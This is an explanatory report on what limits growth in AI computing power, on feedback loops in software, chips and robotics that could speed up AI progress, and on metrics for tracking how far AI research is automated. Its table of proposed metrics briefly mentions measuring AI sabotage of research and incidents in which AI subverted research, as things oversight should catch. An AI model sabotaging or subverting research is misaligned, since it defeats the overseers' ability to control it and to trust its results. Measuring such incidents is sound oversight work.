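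Training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year if the stock of chips grows only 2.5-fold, because the largest run's share of the world's capacity would double each year. But there is still some room for larger runs. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI lists, which Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If each H100 does 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40 per cent of that, then in 90 days the site could complete a run more than four times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

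Spending has grown at a similar pace. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to rise by a further 75 per cent in 2026 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

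Most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending rather than better chips. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their cost doubled every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year. If spending stopped growing and performance per dollar kept rising at that rate, purchases of new computing power would grow about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

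### Chips, packaging and memory

AI chips are made in several stages, each with scarce capacity. One factory prints the processor on silicon, another makes stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips.

Memory is currently the clearest shortage. The IEA says the shortage developed within about six months and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, lists memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks that take roughly two to six years to clear.

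Output can still jump despite these shortages. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. But one supplier's jump is weak evidence about the whole industry, since Broadcom may have used memory and packaging that would otherwise have gone to rival chips.

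### Electricity and the grid

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Earlier in 2026 the IEA had projected 950, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030.

The IEA's projected tripling in five years means that electricity use grows by only 25 per cent a year, but computing can grow faster because chips are also doing more with each unit of electricity. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold, in line with its average since 2022, each kilowatt-hour delivered about 2.2 times as much computing as the year before. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of machines. If such gains continued,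 the projected growth in electricity would allow computing to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If computing per kilowatt-hour rose by only a third each year, the limit would be about 1.7-fold.

Getting power to a particular site on time is the harder problem. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, including wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the IEA's November outlook. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than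 the whole market now uses at its peak.

Some developers are trying to avoid the queue by burning gas on site. Kauf reports 47 gigawatts of such projects in the United States. Only about a fifth have started clearing land or building, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. A site with its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, so buyers have to queue for those too. Kauf gives turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines the same timeline as memory and packaging, roughly two to six years.

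Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of it, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, so the cancelled projects are equivalent to two or three of the largest sites. But $85 billion is only about an eighth of what the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026 alone, and developers may have moved some of the projects elsewhere. Opposition has therefore had a modest effect so far, but it could matter much more if it spreads.

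Construction has continued despite the power shortage. AI-focused data centres more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. But the agency thinks bottlenecks have made the fastest scenarios for the next few years less likely, and sees more room for growth after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

### Borrowing and the size of the economy

The largest cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their businesses in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend on lenders and investors.

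The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's figures. The large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects financing needs to rise again in 2027 and warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors lower their expectations of AI revenue.

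None of this shows that money has run out. Lenders are still lending, and share prices had partly recovered from a sharp fall the week before the report. But unlike the supply of memory or grid connections, finance can tighten within weeks, and a company that cannot borrow may be unable to buy chips and power even when they are available.

Even if lenders were willing, spending could not keep growing at its present rate for long, because it would outgrow the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the possibility that "we run out of GDP", and credit the argument to forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, a co-author. The table assumes that spending starts at $0.7 trillion and keeps growing at 75 per cent a year, the rate the IEA expects for 2026, and compares it with a world economy of about $120 trillion.

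| Year | Capital spending at 75 per cent growth | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6 per cent |
| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | 1.8 per cent |
| 2030 | $6.6 trillion | 5.5 per cent |
| 2032 | $20 trillion | 17 per cent |

Anthropic would reach the limit sooner. If its annual spending on compute quadrupled every year, it would rise from about $40 billion in 2026 to $10 trillion in 2030.

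The economy need not be a fixed limit, however, because better AI also brings in money for more chips. The IEA notes that the main providers of AI models reported a fivefold increase in revenue in a year. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this loop, in which more capable AI raises revenue, and the revenue buys compute and data that make AI more capable. This makes it easier for the combined strength of the loops to exceed 1, the threshold for acceleration. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, but economic loops with a strength of 0.4 would take the total above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and they point out that investors still fund most of the AI companies' budgets, based on their expectations.

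### Which limit comes first

On present evidence, memory supply is the most likely limit on the world's computing capacity until the end of 2027. It affects every maker of advanced AI chips, and companies can't avoid it by building elsewhere. Grid connections already restrict where and when companies can build, but developers can look for sites with spare power or generate their own. Finance looks like the next limit and the least predictable, because a fall in confidence could make it the tightest limit at any time.

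Growth of around 2.5-fold a year therefore looks possible until about 2028. It would be hard to sustain much beyond 2030 unless AI revenue, and eventually the whole economy, grew far faster than they do now, or unless AI made chips and power plants much cheaper to build. OpenAI's own projections, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, also have its compute growing at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

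### How a chip slowdown would affect software

If the supply of chips grew more slowly, training runs would too. In some models, algorithms would also improve more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out the combined effect on METR's time horizon.

They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens it by s per cent. For the algorithmic part of effective compute they use Jones's equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. Algorithmic efficiency then grows r times as fast as experimental compute, where r is again the return to research. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the result is

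growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are compound rates, so half of threefold growth a year is 1.7-fold growth. The table uses the paper's values, 0.45 for s and 0.95 for r.

| Growth in research compute | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 8.5 months |
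| 2.5-fold a year | 10 months |
| 1.7-fold a year | 17 months |
| 1.33-fold a year | 33 months |

The last row is what would follow if companies stopped increasing their spending and relied on better chips alone.

To test whether s stays constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use almost the same algorithms. A single value of s explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizons within the families, and 95 per cent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The relationship held reasonably well over a 10,000-fold range of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They consider these results consistent with the theory but far from decisive.

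They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projected compute. AI would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2029 on the old trend, and in 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer because AI would reach this harder milestone later anyway, so more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period. If the levelling off in the test data is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

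The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that research labour does not matter. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still reduce time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent. But the model excludes a software intelligence explosion, and Whitfill and colleagues say it applies only until one begins. It describes what would follow from a compute bottleneck and is not evidence that one exists. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend only somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed progress up again.

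Recent data do not fit strict proportionality very well. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, compared with every seven months in the older trend, even though growth in sales of computing capacity slowed over the same period. Leading companies' research compute may have grown faster than the world's supply, and models trained to reason at length may have given a one-off boost. Still, a forecast that ties progress so tightly to compute would not have predicted the acceleration.

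### Export controls as a partial test

American export controls are closer to an experiment, because they restrict some developers' chips but not others'. Chinese companies had partly avoided the controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

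The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would keep its researchers and its AI agents' skills, so the forecast suggests that neither could readily replace the missing chips.

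We can't infer how strongly progress depends on compute from this forecast without knowing how much compute Moonshot would lose. If it lost half and progressed half as fast, its pace would be proportional to its compute. If it lost nine-tenths and still progressed half as fast, the elasticity of its pace with respect to compute would be only about 0.3. The delay might also come from the final training run, which takes longer on fewer chips even if research continues as before. The delay is also only a forecast, and it comes from a company with an interest in having the rule relaxed.

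But Chinese laboratories' results so far suggest that developers with fewer chips can stay fairly close to the leaders, at least in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. No other model with downloadable weights did better.

Followers can copy leaders' methods and train on stronger models' outputs, so the progress of Chinese companies depends partly on the leaders' compute as well as their own. Their steady lag of six months is therefore consistent with compute limiting how fast everyone advances, and it does not show that they could have led with the same chips. Their own supply was also growing, partly through the rented chips, so their record is weak evidence about progress on a fixed stock.

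The new rule could provide better evidence of how much chips matter to a follower. If Chinese laboratories lose much of their compute but the lag stays at about six months, chips matter less than Moonshot fears. A widening lag would be harder to interpret, because American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

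## Could AI speed up the making of its own hardware?

Even if a fixed stock of chips holds back software progress, AI could still help make better chips and more of them. Forethought describes two such feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing processes. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and power plants this requires.

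### Better chips from the same factories

The chip-technology loop starts when AI systems do the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on silicon. Existing factories use the results to make faster chips. AI developers train and run better models on these chips, and the models then do more and better chip research.

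The delay depends on what AI improves. A factory can often start printing a new design at once, but needs many months to produce chips in large numbers. A new manufacturing process takes further months to introduce in factories. A better printing machine takes longer still, because ASML has to build it and a factory has to install it.

Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold with the current kind of technology and about a million-fold in total. The larger figure is for chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, computing per dollar now doubles about every two years. At that pace, a 100-fold gain would take 13 years and a million-fold gain would take 40.

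Historically, each doubling of inputs to chip research yielded roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, a far higher return than most estimates for software. However, those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking. If AI increased only a fifth of them, the loop would be at the threshold for acceleration. Chip sales also grew enormously over the same period, so some of the fall in the cost of computing may have come from larger-scale production. Forethought gives a 65 per cent chance that this loop could sustain acceleration alone, and a 75 per cent chance that it could do so in combination with the software loop.

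### Robots that build chip factories

In the chip-production loop, robots mine and transport raw materials, build chip factories and run them. Developers use the extra chips to train and run better AI. This AI designs better robots, which build more factories. Forethought expects companies to automate this work last, because it involves many physical skills and robotics has progressed slowly.

Building a new chip factory takes years, and Forethought expects that making millions of humanoid robots would take years too, even with a perfect design.

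| Loop | Main delay in each round | Room to increase effective compute | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | About 10^12-fold | 50 per cent |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | About 10^6-fold | 65 per cent |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 10^5-fold on Earth, or 10^14-fold with all the sun's energy | 80 per cent |

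Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and its odds leave out regulation and conflict. It gives the chip-production loop the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which would bring the loop to the threshold even without better technology. Any improvement in the robots would push the loop above the threshold, unless raw materials became much harder to extract. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the same odds, but supports them only with qualitative arguments.

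A loop that accelerates can still start slowly. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* discusses an estimate that an economy with free labour, able to reproduce its own machines, would double roughly once a year, even under heavy regulation. That is slower than the recent growth of AI computing capacity. Robots could keep the supply of chips growing once spending on AI stopped outpacing the economy, but for some time the supply might not grow faster than it does today.

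### Revenue and investment

The financial loop, in which better AI brings in revenue or investment to buy more chips, does not require AI-designed chips or robots. Cunningham and colleagues say it already operates within individual companies. A single company can usually get more chips by spending more, but if every company does so while memory is scarce, part of the money only raises prices.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several generations, with the first gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026. Even with a contract, the first chips were due most of a year later at the earliest. AMD (2025) also gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares on agreed terms. If investors expect AI to make AMD more valuable, the warrant gains value too, which could help OpenAI pay for the chips before the revenue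 from AI arrives.

### How weak loops can combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

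A simplified example with two sectors shows why. Suppose the size of the AI workforce equals its software efficiency multiplied by its chip performance, and this workforce does the research in both sectors. The return to research is 0.7 in software and 0.6 in chips. If research effort doubles, software efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62, and chip performance by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. Either gain alone would less than double the workforce, but together they multiply it by 2.46.

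The table follows the effect of that first doubling through later rounds.

| Round | Growth of workforce from software alone | From chips alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 times | 1.52 times | 2.46 times |
| 2 | 1.40 times | 1.28 times | 3.23 times |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 1.16 times | 4.59 times |
| 4 | 1.18 times | 1.09 times | 7.24 times |

The effect fades in the first two cases and grows in the third, where the two returns add up to 1.3. With two sectors like these, growth accelerates if the returns add up to more than 1. For larger networks, Cunningham and colleagues arrange the elasticities between all the sectors in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself, exceeds 1. The example assumes that new chips replace old ones immediately, so it doesn't show how long a round takes.

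Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to the financial loop. In simplified notation, their condition for acceleration is

(λ × e × c)/β + y × t + (c × y × x)/β > 1

The first term is the strength of the software loop, the second covers spending on training compute and data, and the third covers spending on research compute. The variable y is how strongly revenue responds to AI capability, t is how strongly capability responds to training compute and data, and x is how strongly the pace of algorithmic improvement responds to research compute. If β, c and t are all 1, λ × e is 0.6, y is 0.3 and x is 0.5, the terms are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. They add up to 1.05, just enough for acceleration. The formula assumes that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to revenue.

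In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, growth goes to infinity within six years with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but physical work would be hard to automate that quickly. If each generation of chip factories took two or three years to build, six years would allow only two or three generations, so growth that fast would have to come mostly from software, chip design and spending.

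### What AI has already improved

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits for AMD and for Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models rewrote the code describing key parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor. AMD had already optimised these parts heavily, but the new versions improved measures of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally take about a year. For parts of AMD's next flagship central processor, the gains were below 10 per cent.

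The 14 per cent figure is the best result for any part, so the whole chip probably gained less. Even a 14 per cent rise in its computing per dollar would equal only four or five months of normal progress. OpenAI has an interest in AMD's success because of the warrant, but AMD has already included some of the changes in a chip design it sent for manufacture, which is a good sign that they work.

凤凰网 reports that AI reduced the circuit area of Jalapeño's vector units by about 13 per cent and of its matrix-multiplication units by about 10 per cent. One redesigned multiplier took up 15 per cent less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on finished chips confirmed the improvements.

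The evidence on design time is weaker. OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño went from design to production in nine months with the help of its models. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, puts this at half the typical development time, but nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. The chip-industry publication SemiAnalysis accepts that AI sped up the work but also credits generous spending, pragmatic design choices and a strong team. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear how extensively the two companies used AI.

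Google has used AI to arrange circuits on its TPU chips, although outside researchers have disputed how much the method improves on ordinary design software. AI can also speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. A company can use a faster kernel on its existing chips straight away, but this one had a small effect on total training time because most of that time went on other calculations.

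These are all one-off gains. Making one chip 14 per cent better doesn't make later chips improve any faster. If AI found another 14 per cent in every generation, hardware would improve at a higher but constant rate. Acceleration would sustain itself only if earlier gains made later ones larger or quicker to arrive, and none of these cases yet provides evidence of that. Chan and colleagues point out that a mild version of the loop is quite old, since better chips have long powered better chip-design tools.

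Faster design also shortens only part of each round. OpenAI began using AI on Jalapeño in early 2025 and planned to install the chips from late 2026. Suppose a chip takes nine months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and install. Even if AI reduced the design time to zero, new generations would arrive every 12 months instead of every 21.

### Whether hardware only delays an explosion

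Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the first, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate AI progress, but adding chip production accelerates it gradually, until effective compute doubles within months or less. In the second, software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst and then slows, and the hardware feedback loops take over later. In the third, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays before software progress noticeably slows.

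Hardware delays an explosion in the first two scenarios but doesn't prevent it. The length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits how fast these loops can grow. If each generation of factories and robots can build four times as much capacity as the one before, capacity grows by 59 per cent a year when a generation takes three years, and quadruples every year when it takes one.

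*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that rounds of chip production cannot get much shorter soon, even with AI that matches human abilities and controls humanoid robots. Chip-making equipment has lead times of 12 to 18 months. Engineers at a new factory have to run silicon through thousands of steps, study the failures and adjust the process, and even a perfect analyst would have to wait for each batch. Concrete needs time to cure, and engineers cannot quickly test for faults that only appear with age. The essay estimates that the growth rate of chip manufacturing might rise by only 20 to 30 per cent over two or three years, for example from 20 per cent a year to about 25.

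This is a good argument against a sudden take-off in chip production, but it is less informative about the following decades. Long lead times are partly due to a shortage of suppliers, which robots could eventually relieve, but the time needed to cure concrete or test for ageing is harder to shorten. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, within days. Physics evidently allows computing devices to multiply quickly, but a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and nobody knows whether factories could make general-purpose chips nearly that fast.

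Local opposition could be harder to overcome than any technical delay. It has stopped only a small part of data-centre construction so far, but an industrial economy that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years, with far more mines, factories and power plants for people to object to. Forethought expects countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to have an advantage in expanding this quickly. Opposition in one country might move construction abroad without stopping it, although chip factories would be harder to relocate than data centres because they depend on specialised suppliers in several countries.

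## What should be counted to track the automation of AI research?

The most obvious measure of automation is the share of AI research that AI already does, but this share depends on whether one counts tasks, working hours, code, experiments, spending or discoveries. In August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, according to Chan and colleagues, although these systems had been writing more than 80 per cent of its approved code since at least May. Even the figure for code varies between reports of the same Anthropic publication. The Next Web titled its article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while a headline in The Decoder put the share at over 90 per cent.

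### One laboratory, several shares

A hypothetical laboratory completes 1,000 tasks a month. Nine hundred are small jobs, such as fixing a bug or plotting a result, that would each take a skilled person one hour. The other 100, such as working out why a training run failed or choosing which idea to scale up, take 21 hours each. AI does all the small jobs and people do the rest.

| What is counted | AI's part of the total | AI's share |
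|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 of 1,000 | 90 per cent |
| Working hours, at human speed | 900 of 3,000 | 30 per cent |
| Working hours, by the clock | 30 of 2,130 | 1.4 per cent |
| Spending on labour | $9,000 of $429,000 | 2 per cent |

The table assumes that AI takes two minutes and costs $10 per small job, and that people cost $200 an hour. All four shares are correct.

Counting code, experiments or discoveries would produce different estimates again. Computer logs can record whether a person or an AI agent launched an experiment, but not whose idea it was. Discoveries matter most for the feedback loop, but they are rare and hard to attribute, since one advance may combine a person's question, an agent's code and another person's judgement of the results. AI's share of discoveries could also be far below its share of code. Owen and Bye (2026) found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that agents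 working alone achieved at most 15 per cent of the gain from a training method that people had discovered.

The share also depends on what counts as AI research. CSET includes the design and manufacture of better hardware, but counts only work that improves AI capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes research on safety and security, and describes a process of ideas, experiments and analysis that leaves out chip-making. A company whose agents write most of its training code but rarely work on chips would probably score higher under the definition without hardware.

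### Why a share is not a speed-up

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation only helps until the other parts take up most of the time. Amdahl's law also applies to research:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people must do the rest, the whole job still takes a tenth of the original time, so output rises at most tenfold.

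| Share of original time | AI works twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

In the imaginary laboratory, AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, but those tasks originally took only 30 per cent of the working time. AI can therefore make the laboratory at most 1.4 times as fast. The Next Web reports a real case at Anthropic, where AI now writes code so quickly that the company's progress depends on how fast people can review it.

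Even a tenfold gain requires people to change jobs. Suppose that 90 of a laboratory's 100 staff write code, the other ten choose which experiments to run, and everyone is fully busy. AI then takes over all the coding. If the 90 coders can't help choose experiments, output does not rise at all. If they choose as well as the original ten, output rises tenfold. If each is half as good, output rises 5.5-fold.

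Output could also rise more than tenfold if the laboratory changes how it works. Amdahl's law assumes research always needs the same mix of tasks, but a company might test 20 ideas instead of having its best people debate which two are worth testing. Tadepalli's model allows for this, which is why its limit is 367 times the human staff's effort, instead of ten times, when AI does 90 per cent of tasks. But testing 20 ideas takes more chips than testing two, so a company short of compute would stay closer to the tenfold limit.

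New tasks of little value can raise AI's share of the work without raising output much. If the laboratory's AI systems also ran 9,000 one-hour checks a month that nobody would have paid a person to do, AI's share of tasks would rise from 90 to 99 per cent, and its share of work measured by the hours a person would need would rise from 30 to 83 per cent, but people would still finish the same 100 large tasks. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 per cent of their code, because it lets them easily produce a lot of code with very little value.

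To track the share of work done by AI, a company could fix a list of tasks and weight each by the human time it originally took, much as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. The 9,000 extra checks would then not count. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the share relatively useless as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does, but that probably goes too far, since a fixed list would limit the effect of such changes. The list would slowly go out of date, though, as some tasks disappeared and others, such as reading agents' logs, took up more of people's time.

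### Fourteen metrics in four groups

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together, since each can mislead in its own way. The metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and how well people understand and control the research (oversight).

| Group | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on tests of AI research; results of AI alone, people alone and both together; how often oversight catches staged sabotage; misaligned behaviour in tests; yearly savings in compute |
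| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of review; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; capital's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

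Many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened. Test scores change earlier, because a model often shows that it can do a task before a company reorganises its work. But tests have clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research, so a high score doesn't show how soon that reorganisation will come. The number of researchers is an especially late sign, and could even rise before full automation as AI makes each researcher more valuable.

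Chan and colleagues also warn that a company could automate nearly everything and still have to wait for people to do one task, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that task could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics. Amdahl's law implies the same. Raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit on the overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times, and automating the last 1 per cent removes the limit.

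### Spending and compute

Capital's share of research spending is among the easiest metrics to calculate. A company divides its spending on compute for research by its total research spending, including salaries. Its accountants already have the figures, and standard tax definitions of research could make companies easier to compare.

The capital share should rise as AI systems replace people, but it can also change while the extent of automation stays the same. For example, a company that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 75 per cent. If it spends another $2 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 80 per cent. If instead the price of compute halves and the company buys the same amount, the share falls to 60 per cent.

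Spending shares can reveal more than this because, if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues add that if the company has misjudged the value of its inputs, the shares at least show how valuable it believes they are.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how strongly research effort responds to better AI:

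response to capability = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers

The factor γ (gamma) measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, and put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. If AI researchers account for a tenth of research spending, one more point on the index adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15 per cent per point, and so a spending share of 50 to 100 per cent. This is far from a forecast, because the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks. But it shows why the spending share is worth knowing, and that share is still unpublished.

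A breakdown of how companies use compute would supply most of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how much goes to each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, their own use of AI, and customers. If a company's own use grows faster than its customers' use, this suggests automation rather than general growth. Efficiency gains can make these figures misleading because the same work then needs less compute. Companies already track their compute closely, but the figures are commercially sensitive, and in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute.

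Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies publish such a breakdown every two weeks and have outside auditors check it. In their example, 64 per cent of compute goes to research on AI capabilities, 4 per cent to other research, 21 per cent to customers and 4 per cent to screening for misuse, while 7 per cent is idle. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat.

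They aim to verify a slowdown in AI development, so the research figure combines experiments, training, data and AI researchers. Auditors would have to separate these uses to look for a compute bottleneck. The company's own records would help, because the entry for each research job would identify any agent that started it. Auditors could use the same entries to count the experiments AI had launched.

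The split between AI researchers and experiments could even show how well one can replace the other. Suppose a company divides a fixed stock of chips between them to get as much research as possible. The formula for substitution between labour and compute then implies that

chips for AI researchers ÷ chips for experiments is proportional to (efficiency of AI researchers)^(σ−1)

Suppose the chips are split evenly between AI researchers and experiments, and each AI researcher then becomes ten times as efficient. If σ is 0.5, the AI researchers' share of the chips falls to 24 per cent, because experiments have become the scarcer input. Their share stays at 50 per cent if σ is 1 and rises to 91 per cent if σ is 2.

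This test would not work well yet because companies are still giving AI systems tasks that people used to do. That raises the AI researchers' share of compute whatever the value of σ. The 100-fold rise in coding inference as a share of OpenAI's research compute is therefore good evidence of automation, but we can learn little from it about whether AI labour can replace experiments.

### Researchers' time and productivity

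Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what researchers do on their screens. Their employer would then report the average share of time spent on each activity, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI systems and checking their work. A shift from doing the work to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and many employees would object to it.

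Such a shift need not save time. If writing code falls from 40 to 10 per cent of the working week while checking AI's code rises from nothing to 30 per cent, AI has taken over most of the coding but has not freed any time. The laboratory might still gain if the code is better or there is more of it.

Staff surveys are cheaper. Companies can regularly ask researchers how much faster they work with AI, how many hours it saves them and whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. The answers are subjective, and people may overrate a new tool or underrate one they are used to. They may also leave out tasks they no longer think of as part of their job because AI has completely taken them over.

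Even an accurate rating of staff productivity does not show how much faster AI progresses. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported about a fourfold gain, which implies a required uplift of around 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this far too high and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eight times.

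Each of these conversions implies a different view of how much compute matters. With fixed experimental compute and a σ of 1, doubling the pace of progress takes five times the labour if compute has a weight of 0.57, eight times if its weight is 0.67, and 40 times if its weight is 0.81. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.8, 1.6 or 1.3, respectively. We therefore cannot use staff ratings to determine how much compute matters, because we need to know that to interpret them.

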